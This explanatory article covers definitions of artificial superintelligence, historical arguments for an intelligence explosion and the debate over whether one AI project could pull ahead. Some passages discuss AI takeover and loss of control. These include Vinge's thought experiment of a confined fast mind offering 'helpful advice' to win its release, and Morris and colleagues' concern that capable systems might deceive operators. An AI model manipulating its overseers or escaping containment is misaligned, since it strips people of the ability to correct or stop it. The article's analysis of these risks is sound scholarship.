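# Artificial superintelligence: whether humans could compete with it or control it

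## What superintelligence means and how it differs from general intelligence

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI that would greatly outperform humans in virtually every intellectual field, including mathematics, persuasion and strategy. Researchers usually place it after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a capable human. Both differ from narrow AI, which does one task or one family of tasks. For example, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess.

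People disagree about whether they could compete with or control machines that exceeded them at everything, and part of the disagreement is about words. "Everything" normally means every cognitive task, so a superintelligence need not be able to lay bricks. "Exceed" is harder to define. It may mean beating a typical person, the best specialist in each field, or the whole of humanity working together with its tools.

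### Definitions of AGI and superintelligence

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The definition leaves open whether the intellect is a computer or living tissue, and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community. These can do things no individual can, but Bostrom does not count them as intellects, and they do some things worse than one person. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Bostrom's 2014 book, which *AI as IA* (2025) quotes at length, keeps the breadth of the definition ("virtually all domains of interest") and adds a category of "domain-specific" superintelligence for machines like Deep Blue. The book also distinguishes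 kinds of superintelligence based on speed, numbers and quality of thought.

Companies have tended to define their goals by the work AI can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by three of OpenAI's leaders, described superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". It said that within ten years AI systems could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. "Most domains" is a weaker requirement than Bostrom's "practically every field", but the comparison with a corporation adds a measure of the quantity of work, which Bostrom's definition does not include.

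*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes a single scale for rating AI systems by their performance (how well they do a task) and their generality (how wide a range of tasks they do that well). Above the lowest level, the scale compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared with adults fluent in English.

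| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Competent AGI |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | Expert AGI |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | Exceptional AGI |
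| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | Artificial superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues think most older notions of AGI fit Level 2, but that the definition in OpenAI's charter fits Level 4. On their scale, AGI as OpenAI defines it is therefore one level below superintelligence. They also object to the charter's use of economic value as a measure, because some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value, and because law or custom might keep a system from doing a job it is able to do.

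Other definitions of AGI overlap with superintelligence even more. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes one that defines AGI as AI that performs all cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, which counts as superintelligence on the DeepMind scale. METR's *AGI*, an overview by a group that evaluates AI models, also lists purely economic tests, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% annual growth in world output. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree about what AI can do but define the term differently.

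### Better than whom

Even Level 5 is a weaker standard than it seems. A system is rated on its performance on most tasks, and Morris and colleagues do not specify the share. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, so some person could still outperform a Level 5 system on a few tasks. The system is also compared with individual people, who usually compete as part of firms, laboratories and governments.

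A later DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a higher standard for this reason. It reserves the word "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. These hypothetical experts have only the technology of 2010. Some such limit is necessary, even if this one looks arbitrary, because people can do more with better tools. With no limit, humanity could match a superintelligence at any task by building a superintelligence and using it.

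The forum post *Clarifying and predicting AGI* compares AI systems with people who have limited time. A "one-minute AGI" beats most experts given one minute per task. For superintelligence, the post extends the comparison to all 8 billion people working together for a year. That is on the order of ten thousand times the human labor in the DeepMind test, though nobody knows how to coordinate 8 billion people.

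These gaps matter for competition because a system could beat every living scientist individually and still lose to a research field. It could also outperform a research field as it was in 2010 but lose to one that has powerful AI. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter test, under which a system counts as superintelligent only if adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its results. They set this test aside, partly because it might be much harder to meet, and partly because people would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

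### Averages and superiority in every field

The best-known attempt to define machine intelligence mathematically avoids human comparisons altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and arrive at this formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

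Here π (pi) is the agent being tested, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions, such as a program, an animal or a person. μ (mu) is one environment, meaning a task with its rules and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with each extra bit. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence, in effect a weighted average of its expected rewards across all environments in E.

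Deep Blue would score low under this formula. It gets a high reward at chess, but chess carries a small weight because it is complex, and the machine gets little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter point out that a crude learner would outscore it by recording which action has brought the most reward after each observation and repeating that action nine times in ten. AIXI, a theoretical agent, achieves the highest possible score, but no computer can run it.

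Legg and Hutter cannot weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many, so they give simpler ones more weight. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 predicts 10, although a more complicated rule fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter also concede that nobody can compute K exactly and that the ranking of two agents can depend on which reference computer one uses to measure program length.

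The averaging itself is the problem when the question is whether humans could compete. The scores below are invented, with equal weights to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Field | Best human | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80 | 100 | 85 |
| Programming | 80 | 100 | 85 |
| Biology | 80 | 100 | 85 |
| Strategy | 80 | 95 | 85 |
| Persuasion | 80 | 40 | 85 |
| Average | 80 | 87 | 85 |

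System A has the highest average, but a good human negotiator would easily beat it at persuasion. System B has a lower average but beats the best human in every field, including persuasion. Legg and Hutter's weights can hide a weakness like A's even more. An environment whose description is 20 bits longer counts about a millionth as much, so an agent could fail at an intricate task and lose almost none of its universal intelligence score.

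The same problem has come up with a practical test. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adapts the test batteries psychologists use on people to score AI systems from 0 to 100%, where 100% means matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score is a simple average over ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory and long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that such an average lets exceptional strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another.

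### Capability, control and competition

Whether humans could control a system is a separate question from whether it outperforms them in every field. Control is the ability of humans to direct, correct or stop a system against its own tendencies, and Bostrom's definition does not address it. Nobody can compete with a modern chess engine, but anybody can close the program. A computer worm is unintelligent software, yet even its author may be unable to stop it after releasing it.

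Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, on a scale that runs from no AI, through tools and collaborators, to a fully autonomous agent. They argue that greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but that designers and users still choose the level. They might, for example, build an AGI and decide not to let it act alone. Morris and colleagues expect many of the most extreme risks to appear at capability Levels 4 and 5, where a system that outperforms its operators might deceive them to pursue a badly specified goal.

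The chess comparison is weak here because an engine that is superhuman only at chess has no skill that helps it stop its operator from closing it. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would also be better than people at persuasion, planning and computer security, the skills that would matter in a contest over control. This makes it plausible that a more capable system would be uncontrollable, but that conclusion still depends on further premises about what the system tends to do, what it has access to and what its overseers can detect.

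Competing with a system means holding one's own against it in markets, politics or conflict, with whatever tools and allies one has. This differs from controlling the system, and either is possible without the other. Office workers may lose their jobs to an AI that obeys their employer perfectly. A government that has lost control of one system might still be able to compete with it with the help of other systems.

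Alignment, which means making a system's goals match what its makers or users intend, is different from control. An aligned system may do what its makers want even if no one has the power to stop it, and restrictions may safely contain a system that is misaligned. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* lists the two as separate requirements, that powerful systems be "aligned with human intent" and "subject to human control". METR counts it as loss of control when people passively give up oversight, as well as when an AI actively undermines it.

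### Whether superintelligence is a final stage

AI may not advance in distinct steps from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence, partly because its abilities are uneven. Current models already exceed humans in many respects and fall short in others, so, as Genewein and colleagues note, the first system to reach the human median on most tasks will already be superhuman on many of them. There may never be a machine that is simply "human-level". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively, because small changes in wording or format can flip its performance. Generality may also come in degrees. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize the DeepMind levels for treating generality as all or nothing, and distinguish five grades instead.

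People would have to choose where to draw any sharp line between AGI and superintelligence. Intelligence forms a continuum on Legg and Hutter's measure, and Genewein and colleagues see no need to mark exact thresholds on it. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical thresholds for its labels (its "self-improving AI" must, among other things, keep improving in at least one domain for seven consecutive days), but it also allows them to tighten over time. Measurement is another obstacle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor offer robust comparisons with people.

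"Final" is also doubtful because a stronger superintelligence than any given one is possible, up to physical limits and the unreachable ideal of AIXI. Genewein and colleagues therefore think a series of upheavals may be a better image than one great step. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the staircase altogether. It argues that human intelligence is itself a bundle of specialized skills, so there is no reason to expect the most capable machines to match the human range. It considers the speed at which a system learns important new tasks a better measure.

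*Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that some developers now treat AGI as a waypoint and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, increasingly prefers to speak of superintelligence. It suggests that a distant goal may be commercially useful, because companies can present each product as a stepping stone and put off questions of audit and liability. Without a clear threshold, the order in which a system acquires abilities may matter more than when it earns the label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

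## Why machines were expected to surpass humans in every field, 1951–2014

In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He supposed that thinking machines were possible and considered what would happen if people built them. He expected the machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, people would have to expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), where a nation has destroyed its machines for fear that they would evolve into its masters.

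Turing did not explain how cleverness would give machines control, and he also described a milder outcome. In another 1951 remark, which Wilks quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), he imagined people keeping the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. He thought humans would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

### Machines that act too fast to correct

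In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that people could lose control of machines even if the machines were not more intelligent than they were. He rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

His counterexample was a program that played checkers. It gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and chose the move with the highest total. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed its past games and adjusted the weights to fit the ones it had won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer, although it was still clumsy in the endgame.

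Wiener allowed that people may be able to understand any machine they build sooner or later, but the danger is that they understand it too late. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles falls over because they cannot sense their body's position. An off switch is similarly useless if nobody knows in time that they should press it. In his example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, the owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

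If people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Wiener pictured a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the scoring rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even though the country does not survive. He also saw a contradiction in wanting a machine to be a perfect servant. People want a slave to be intelligent enough to be useful and subservient enough to be safe, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

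The argument from speed is strongest for actions that are quick and irreversible. A factory owner who checks the warehouse every week can avoid the bankruptcy Wiener described, however fast the machines run. Wiener also expected the brain to remain better than machines at some level of reasoning for a long time, although that level might keep rising.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, added the idea that machines would improve themselves. Good's 1951 review of a book on calculating machines placed the threshold between a machine inferior to humans and one superior to them at the point where it could do its own programming. By 1959, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he was calling the result an "explosion". The best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First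 Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and its steps are these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
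5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

If "better" in step 3 means better than the machine itself, the step does not quite follow from steps 1 and 2, which imply only that the machine designs better than any person does. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap. A machine that is a better designer than humans can design something more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, its design would therefore be more intelligent than the first machine itself.

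Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, so a machine that meets it might still design worse chips than a company of engineers.

Good also needed a reason to expect that anyone would achieve ultraintelligence. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if such a machine could be built, it could probably be made ultraintelligent for double the cost. He offered no evidence for that figure. He also thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built by the end of the twentieth century, but none was. His guess about the design was better. He expected a very large artificial neural network that learned partly by positive and negative reinforcement and was good with language.

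The condition in step 5 is easy to overlook, and Chalmers's quotation of the passage stops just before it. It is a demanding condition, because the machine must already be docile before it tells people how to keep it docile. People much less intelligent than the machine may be unable to tell whether its advice on controlling it is sound, so they depend on its willingness to reveal its own weaknesses. Steps 1 to 4 give no reason to expect docility, because they concern only the machine's abilities, not how it tends to behave.

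Good thought the machines might not be docile. In 1959 he wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes (at least £100 billion, by an estimate he cited), but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value could be negative. Yet he opened the same paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

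### Vinge on faster and better minds

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, used "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over progress and people's existing models of the world stop working. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

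Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity," a mind like a human's that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity," a mind that thinks in a better way. He suggested that speeding up a dog's mind might produce a thousand years of dog experience in a short time, but perhaps no human insight. Cleverly rewiring the mind before speeding it up might produce something different.

Vinge's argument against confinement required only weak superhumanity. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could physically isolate superhuman machines, or bind them with rules, and still use their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only limited data access to captors who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to release. Five years for the prisoner would be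 less than three minutes for the captors.

The thought experiment shows how much planning a fast mind could do between two human decisions. It is less convincing on whether the plan would work. The prisoner has to learn what the captors are like, and thinking faster allows more time to consider the evidence but doesn't make it arrive sooner. If a captor takes one minute to answer a question, the prisoner waits almost two years.

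Vinge objected to built-in rules because he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favor the more dangerous models. Similarly, he expected laws against building such machines to fail because the machines offered so great an advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got them first.

He also considered how he might be wrong. Some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the hardware of the time might have been as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Progress in hardware might then level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, leaving very powerful computers that would never "wake up".

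Vinge also proposed intelligence amplification, which would join humans and computers so closely that the combination became superhuman, so people would not have to compete with a separate machine. As one step, he suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. He thought amplification was probably easier than pure AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He had hoped it would also be clearly safer, but concluded that it was not. Amplifying a few individuals could create a "sinister elite", and a machine built from scratch might be more benign than a human mind shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

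### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers thought the subject had suffered from being discussed mostly outside universities, and he tried to state the argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He used three terms. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

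1. People will create AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. AI++ will therefore exist within centuries.

Chalmers chose these long periods to be cautious, and every line of his argument holds only if no "defeater" occurs. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead.

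Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that follow laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

The second premise depends on people first reaching human-level AI by what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain is not obviously extendible either, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm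 or run it for longer.

The third premise, Good's explosion, rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its makers, it can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and 49 such steps multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. If each gain is instead half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence keeps increasing but never gets more than about 21% above the starting point, so it never reaches superintelligence.

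The percentages assume that intelligence is a single quantity with a meaningful scale. Chalmers conceded that if the argument works on one scale, there is almost certainly another, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He therefore gave a second version that does without the word. Let G be any ability that systems can have more or less of, such as programming skill, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G that system x can build into another system. The argument needs two assumptions:

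G′(humans) > G(humans), and G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b) whenever G(a) > G(b)

The first is that people can build something better than themselves at G. The second is that a system with an advantage in G has at least as great an advantage in building G. This has to hold for humans and the chain of systems descended from them. If every system builds the best successor it can, each generation improves on the last by at least the same ratio as the first AI improved on humans, and G grows without limit.

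This establishes an explosion in G alone. An explosion in some other ability H, such as science, war or making peace, follows only if a high enough level of G brings a high level of H with it. Chalmers thought this more plausible for the capacity to do science than to be happy. The link can be indirect, because a superb programmer with no talent for diplomacy might be able to write a program that has this talent.

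### Objections and replies

Some older objections hold that machines cannot think. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system might copy human behavior exactly and still have no mind. Chalmers replied that the argument for superintelligence depends only on behavior, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Roger Penrose held that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answered that, if so, engineers could try to build machines that use those processes.

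The journal that had published the paper followed it with twenty-six commentaries, which Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). By his count, about four wholeheartedly endorsed the singularity and about seven wholeheartedly rejected it. Several of the sceptics thought AI would leave out something essential to human intelligence, such as a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that designers could put AI in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be centered on humans. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

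Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary AI could never give rise to AI++, because under the theory of computation, a machine of one class cannot create a machine of a higher class by computation alone. This objection equates intelligence with computational class. Chalmers pointed out that if humans are ordinary computers in this sense, then a mouse and Einstein belong to the same class. Within that class, intelligence could range as far above Einstein's as below it.

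Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a more damaging criticism of the argument from evolution, noting that intelligent life may be an extremely unlikely accident. Observers can exist only where intelligent life has evolved, so its evolution on Earth is weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Chalmers thought the issue unsettled, but he reduced the argument to a secondary role and relied mainly on brain simulation.

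The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit, as in the 10%, 5%, 2.5% example. Chalmers answered that his argument counts a system as a new generation only if it exceeds its creator by a fixed minimum amount. This answer is correct, but it moves the whole burden to the premise that there will always be another such generation, and that premise depends on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers said as much. He had no knockdown argument for the thesis, thought that his case might turn largely on it, and was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. (The philosopher David Thorstad did so later, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.)

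A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody of Good's argument that shows the same weakness. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Few people expect this. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and pupils' brains limit how much they can improve in any case. AI design may well differ, since designers can change the machine's "brain" as well as what it learns, but Good's wording alone does not establish this.

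Chalmers had a fallback argument that does not depend on the proportionality thesis. Even if no mind could reason much better than the best humans, machines might reason much faster and exist in greater numbers. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved over five years in the Manhattan Project, and thought it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs.

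### Bostrom's three forms and the advantages of digital minds

Bostrom developed the fallback in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which divides superintelligence into three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, summarizes them as follows. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at work that they can split up and do in parallel. To count as one, a group has to vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, though it is not necessarily faster. Speed and quality correspond to Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity.

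In principle, a difference in quality of intelligence might reduce to a difference in speed, because a person with enough paper and patience could carry out any computer program by hand. This is irrelevant in practice, because 10^18 steps would take a person about 32 billion years at one step per second, and the person could finish without understanding the result.

Bostrom expected digital minds to have advantages in all three forms, mostly because of the limits of biology. In a passage that AI Impacts reproduces in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he noted that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Signals travel along nerve fibers at up to about 120 meters per second, compared with 300 million for light. Slower signals also limit how large a mind can be.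 If any two parts must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within a hundredth of a second, a mind made of nerves can be at most about 60 centimeters across, while one that uses light can be 1,500 kilometers across. A brain must also fit inside a skull, whereas a digital mind can move to more powerful hardware, as Kaj Sotala pointed out in a similar survey.

Software has further advantages. A human expert takes decades to raise and train, but developers can duplicate a digital expert in the time it takes to copy a file, provided they have a computer to run it on. Copies can share memory, so each can load what another has learned without studying it. Developers can also edit a digital mind, test the change and undo it if it does harm, which no one can do with a brain.

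The comparison of neurons with processors is the weakest item on this list. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that one clock tick does not correspond to any useful piece of work. On one widely used AI chip, reading from even the nearest memory cache takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next takes 200 to 350. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, partly allows for this by assuming that a thousand transistor operations do the work of one neural operation. A machine performing a billion transistor operations a second would then still be 10,000 times as fast as a fast neuron, which performs a hundred operations a second. But the figure of a thousand is an assumption, and nobody knows how much computation a brain performs. Sotala cites estimates for simulating a brain that run from 10^18 to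 10^25 operations per second, a ten-million-fold range.

Another way to compare speeds is to measure what people do. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behavior conveys about 10 bits of information per second, although the senses take in at least a billion. By that standard, a machine would not have to be very fast to beat a person.

A modest speed-up already goes a long way when combined with copying. Suppose that a company runs a thousand copies of a digital mind, each thinking at 50 times human speed, for one week:

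1,000 copies × 50 × 1 week = 50,000 weeks ≈ 958 years of thinking

Because the copies do not sleep, this equals about 4,200 human working years of 2,000 hours each. However, no copy has thought for more than 50 weeks. The company gets the equivalent of a large institute working for almost a year, not one scholar thinking for 958 years. Extra copies help little with a problem that requires a long chain of ideas, each depending on the last. The copies may also share blind spots, since they start out identical. Work in the physical world gains least, because a six-month drug trial still takes six months, which would feel like 25 years to minds at this speed.

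### How much room there is above human ability

These arguments make it hard to believe that human intelligence is close to the highest possible. Chalmers thought it would be very surprising if evolution had stopped near the limit. Speed and copying strengthen the case because they do not require any discovery about the nature of intelligence. If someone can build one digital mind as capable as a good scientist and can afford the hardware to run a thousand faster ones, those will outperform the scientist on any work limited by thinking time. The failure of Good's forecast suggests that he judged the timing poorly, but it does not show that intelligence has a ceiling.

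The arguments give less support to the stronger claim that machines would surpass people in *every* field. Good assumed it by definition, since the machine that starts his intelligence explosion already surpasses people in all intellectual activities. Chalmers's more careful version instead says that abilities other than G improve only if they correlate with G, and he called the extent of that correlation an open question.

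Fields also differ in how much room they leave for improving on human performance, as Wiener's games illustrate. Tic-tac-toe has a complete theory, and a careful child who knows it can always force at least a draw, even against a superintelligence. Chess and checkers had no complete theory in 1960, and machines went on to beat the best humans at both. Wiener put war and business competition in the same group as chess. It is therefore probably possible to do better at them than people do, but we can't infer from this how much better, or whether the advantage would outweigh a human opponent's greater numbers, money or weapons.

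## Whether one AI project could pull far ahead of all others, 2008–2026

If machines can design better machines, as Good and Chalmers argued, the gains might stay with the first project to build such machines, or they might spread through a whole industry. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Both expected machines to overtake people eventually. Yudkowsky thought that one system in one laboratory could improve itself abruptly enough to leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations at many firms, with no project far ahead of the others.

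### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky argued that an AI could improve itself through feedback. A programmer who writes a better compiler still has the same brain, but an AI that rewrites its own code may become better at rewriting code. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each fission sets off slightly less than one further fission on average, and grows exponentially if it sets off slightly more. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if the returns to self-improvement were balanced so finely that an AI got better at a pace people could comfortably follow. He also argued from human evolution that fairly modest changes to a mind can have enormous effects. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet chimpanzees have no science.

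Hanson answered with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose managers claim that their tools make them better at making tools and that they will soon outgrow the world economy. He asked why an investor should believe them. The engineer Douglas Engelbart had tried something similar in the 1960s. His team built the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext, partly to get better at building such things. The inventions changed the world, but other people copied them, and Engelbart's team never became dominant. Hanson expected AI to develop in the same way, because most innovations are small and every project depends on parts, tools and ideas from outside. To win outright, a project would need one exceptionally large innovation that its rivals could neither copy nor buy.

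The AI industry has so far developed more as Hanson expected. Large language models grew out of published research and need vast amounts of hardware and human writing, and several companies reached similar abilities within months of one another. The design of these systems gives Yudkowsky some support, since a few general learning methods proved more powerful than the large hand-written stores of knowledge that Hanson had found promising. But people did nearly all the research for most of this period, so the feedback central to Yudkowsky's argument had hardly begun.

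In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed making the dispute more precise by having each side state how much additional intelligence it expects from a given investment of thought, so that its claim could be tested against historical evidence. One of his examples was Moore's law, under which chips became twice as powerful about every 18 months while the engineers' brains stayed the same. If the engineers had been programs running on their own chips, and every doubling had taken the same amount of thought, the first doubling would have taken 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5, and the whole infinite series would have finished in three years.

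### A model of self-improvement

Economists have a standard model that drops this assumption. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much useful thinking a given amount of hardware produces. Let L be the amount of research labor and g the rate at which A grows. Then, in suitable units:

g = L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by about 52%, and doubling the level of software lowers it by about 29%. As long as people do the research, a laboratory therefore has to keep hiring to maintain the same growth rate.

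Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives:

g = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β) = A^0.1

Each doubling of A now raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 7%. Growth speeds up whenever λ/β exceeds 1, and here it is 1.2. The table shows what happens for several values if the first doubling takes six months.

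| λ | β | λ/β | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 7.0 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | The same | 5.0 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3.7 years |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 19% shorter | 2.3 years |

In the very long run, whether the value is above or below 1 matters a great deal. At 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into about seven and a half years (physical limits would intervene long before that), while at 0.8 growth keeps slowing down. But a value slightly above 1 does not produce a sudden leap, since the first thousandfold improvement takes about four years at 1.2 and about seven at 0.8.

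One project might pull far ahead when AI automates research. If a company's AI became able to do a researcher's whole job, and the company suddenly had 100 times as much research labor, progress would become about 16 times as fast with λ = 0.6. Even if β were 0.75, so that λ/β was only 0.8 and the burst gradually faded, the company would get its ten doublings in a little over six months, compared with five years at its old pace. The size and abruptness of this jump matter at least as much as λ/β in determining whether one project could pull ahead.

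The jump would be less abrupt if AI took over research tasks a few at a time, because the remaining human tasks would slow overall progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with two kinds of progress, one that increases the amount of AI research done per unit of computing power and another that shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. If the tasks that only humans can do originally took a tenth of the research time and everything else became instantaneous, research would be at most ten times as fast.

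The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth of this kind would last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that ideas become harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physical limits eventually apply. His best-known evidence is a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

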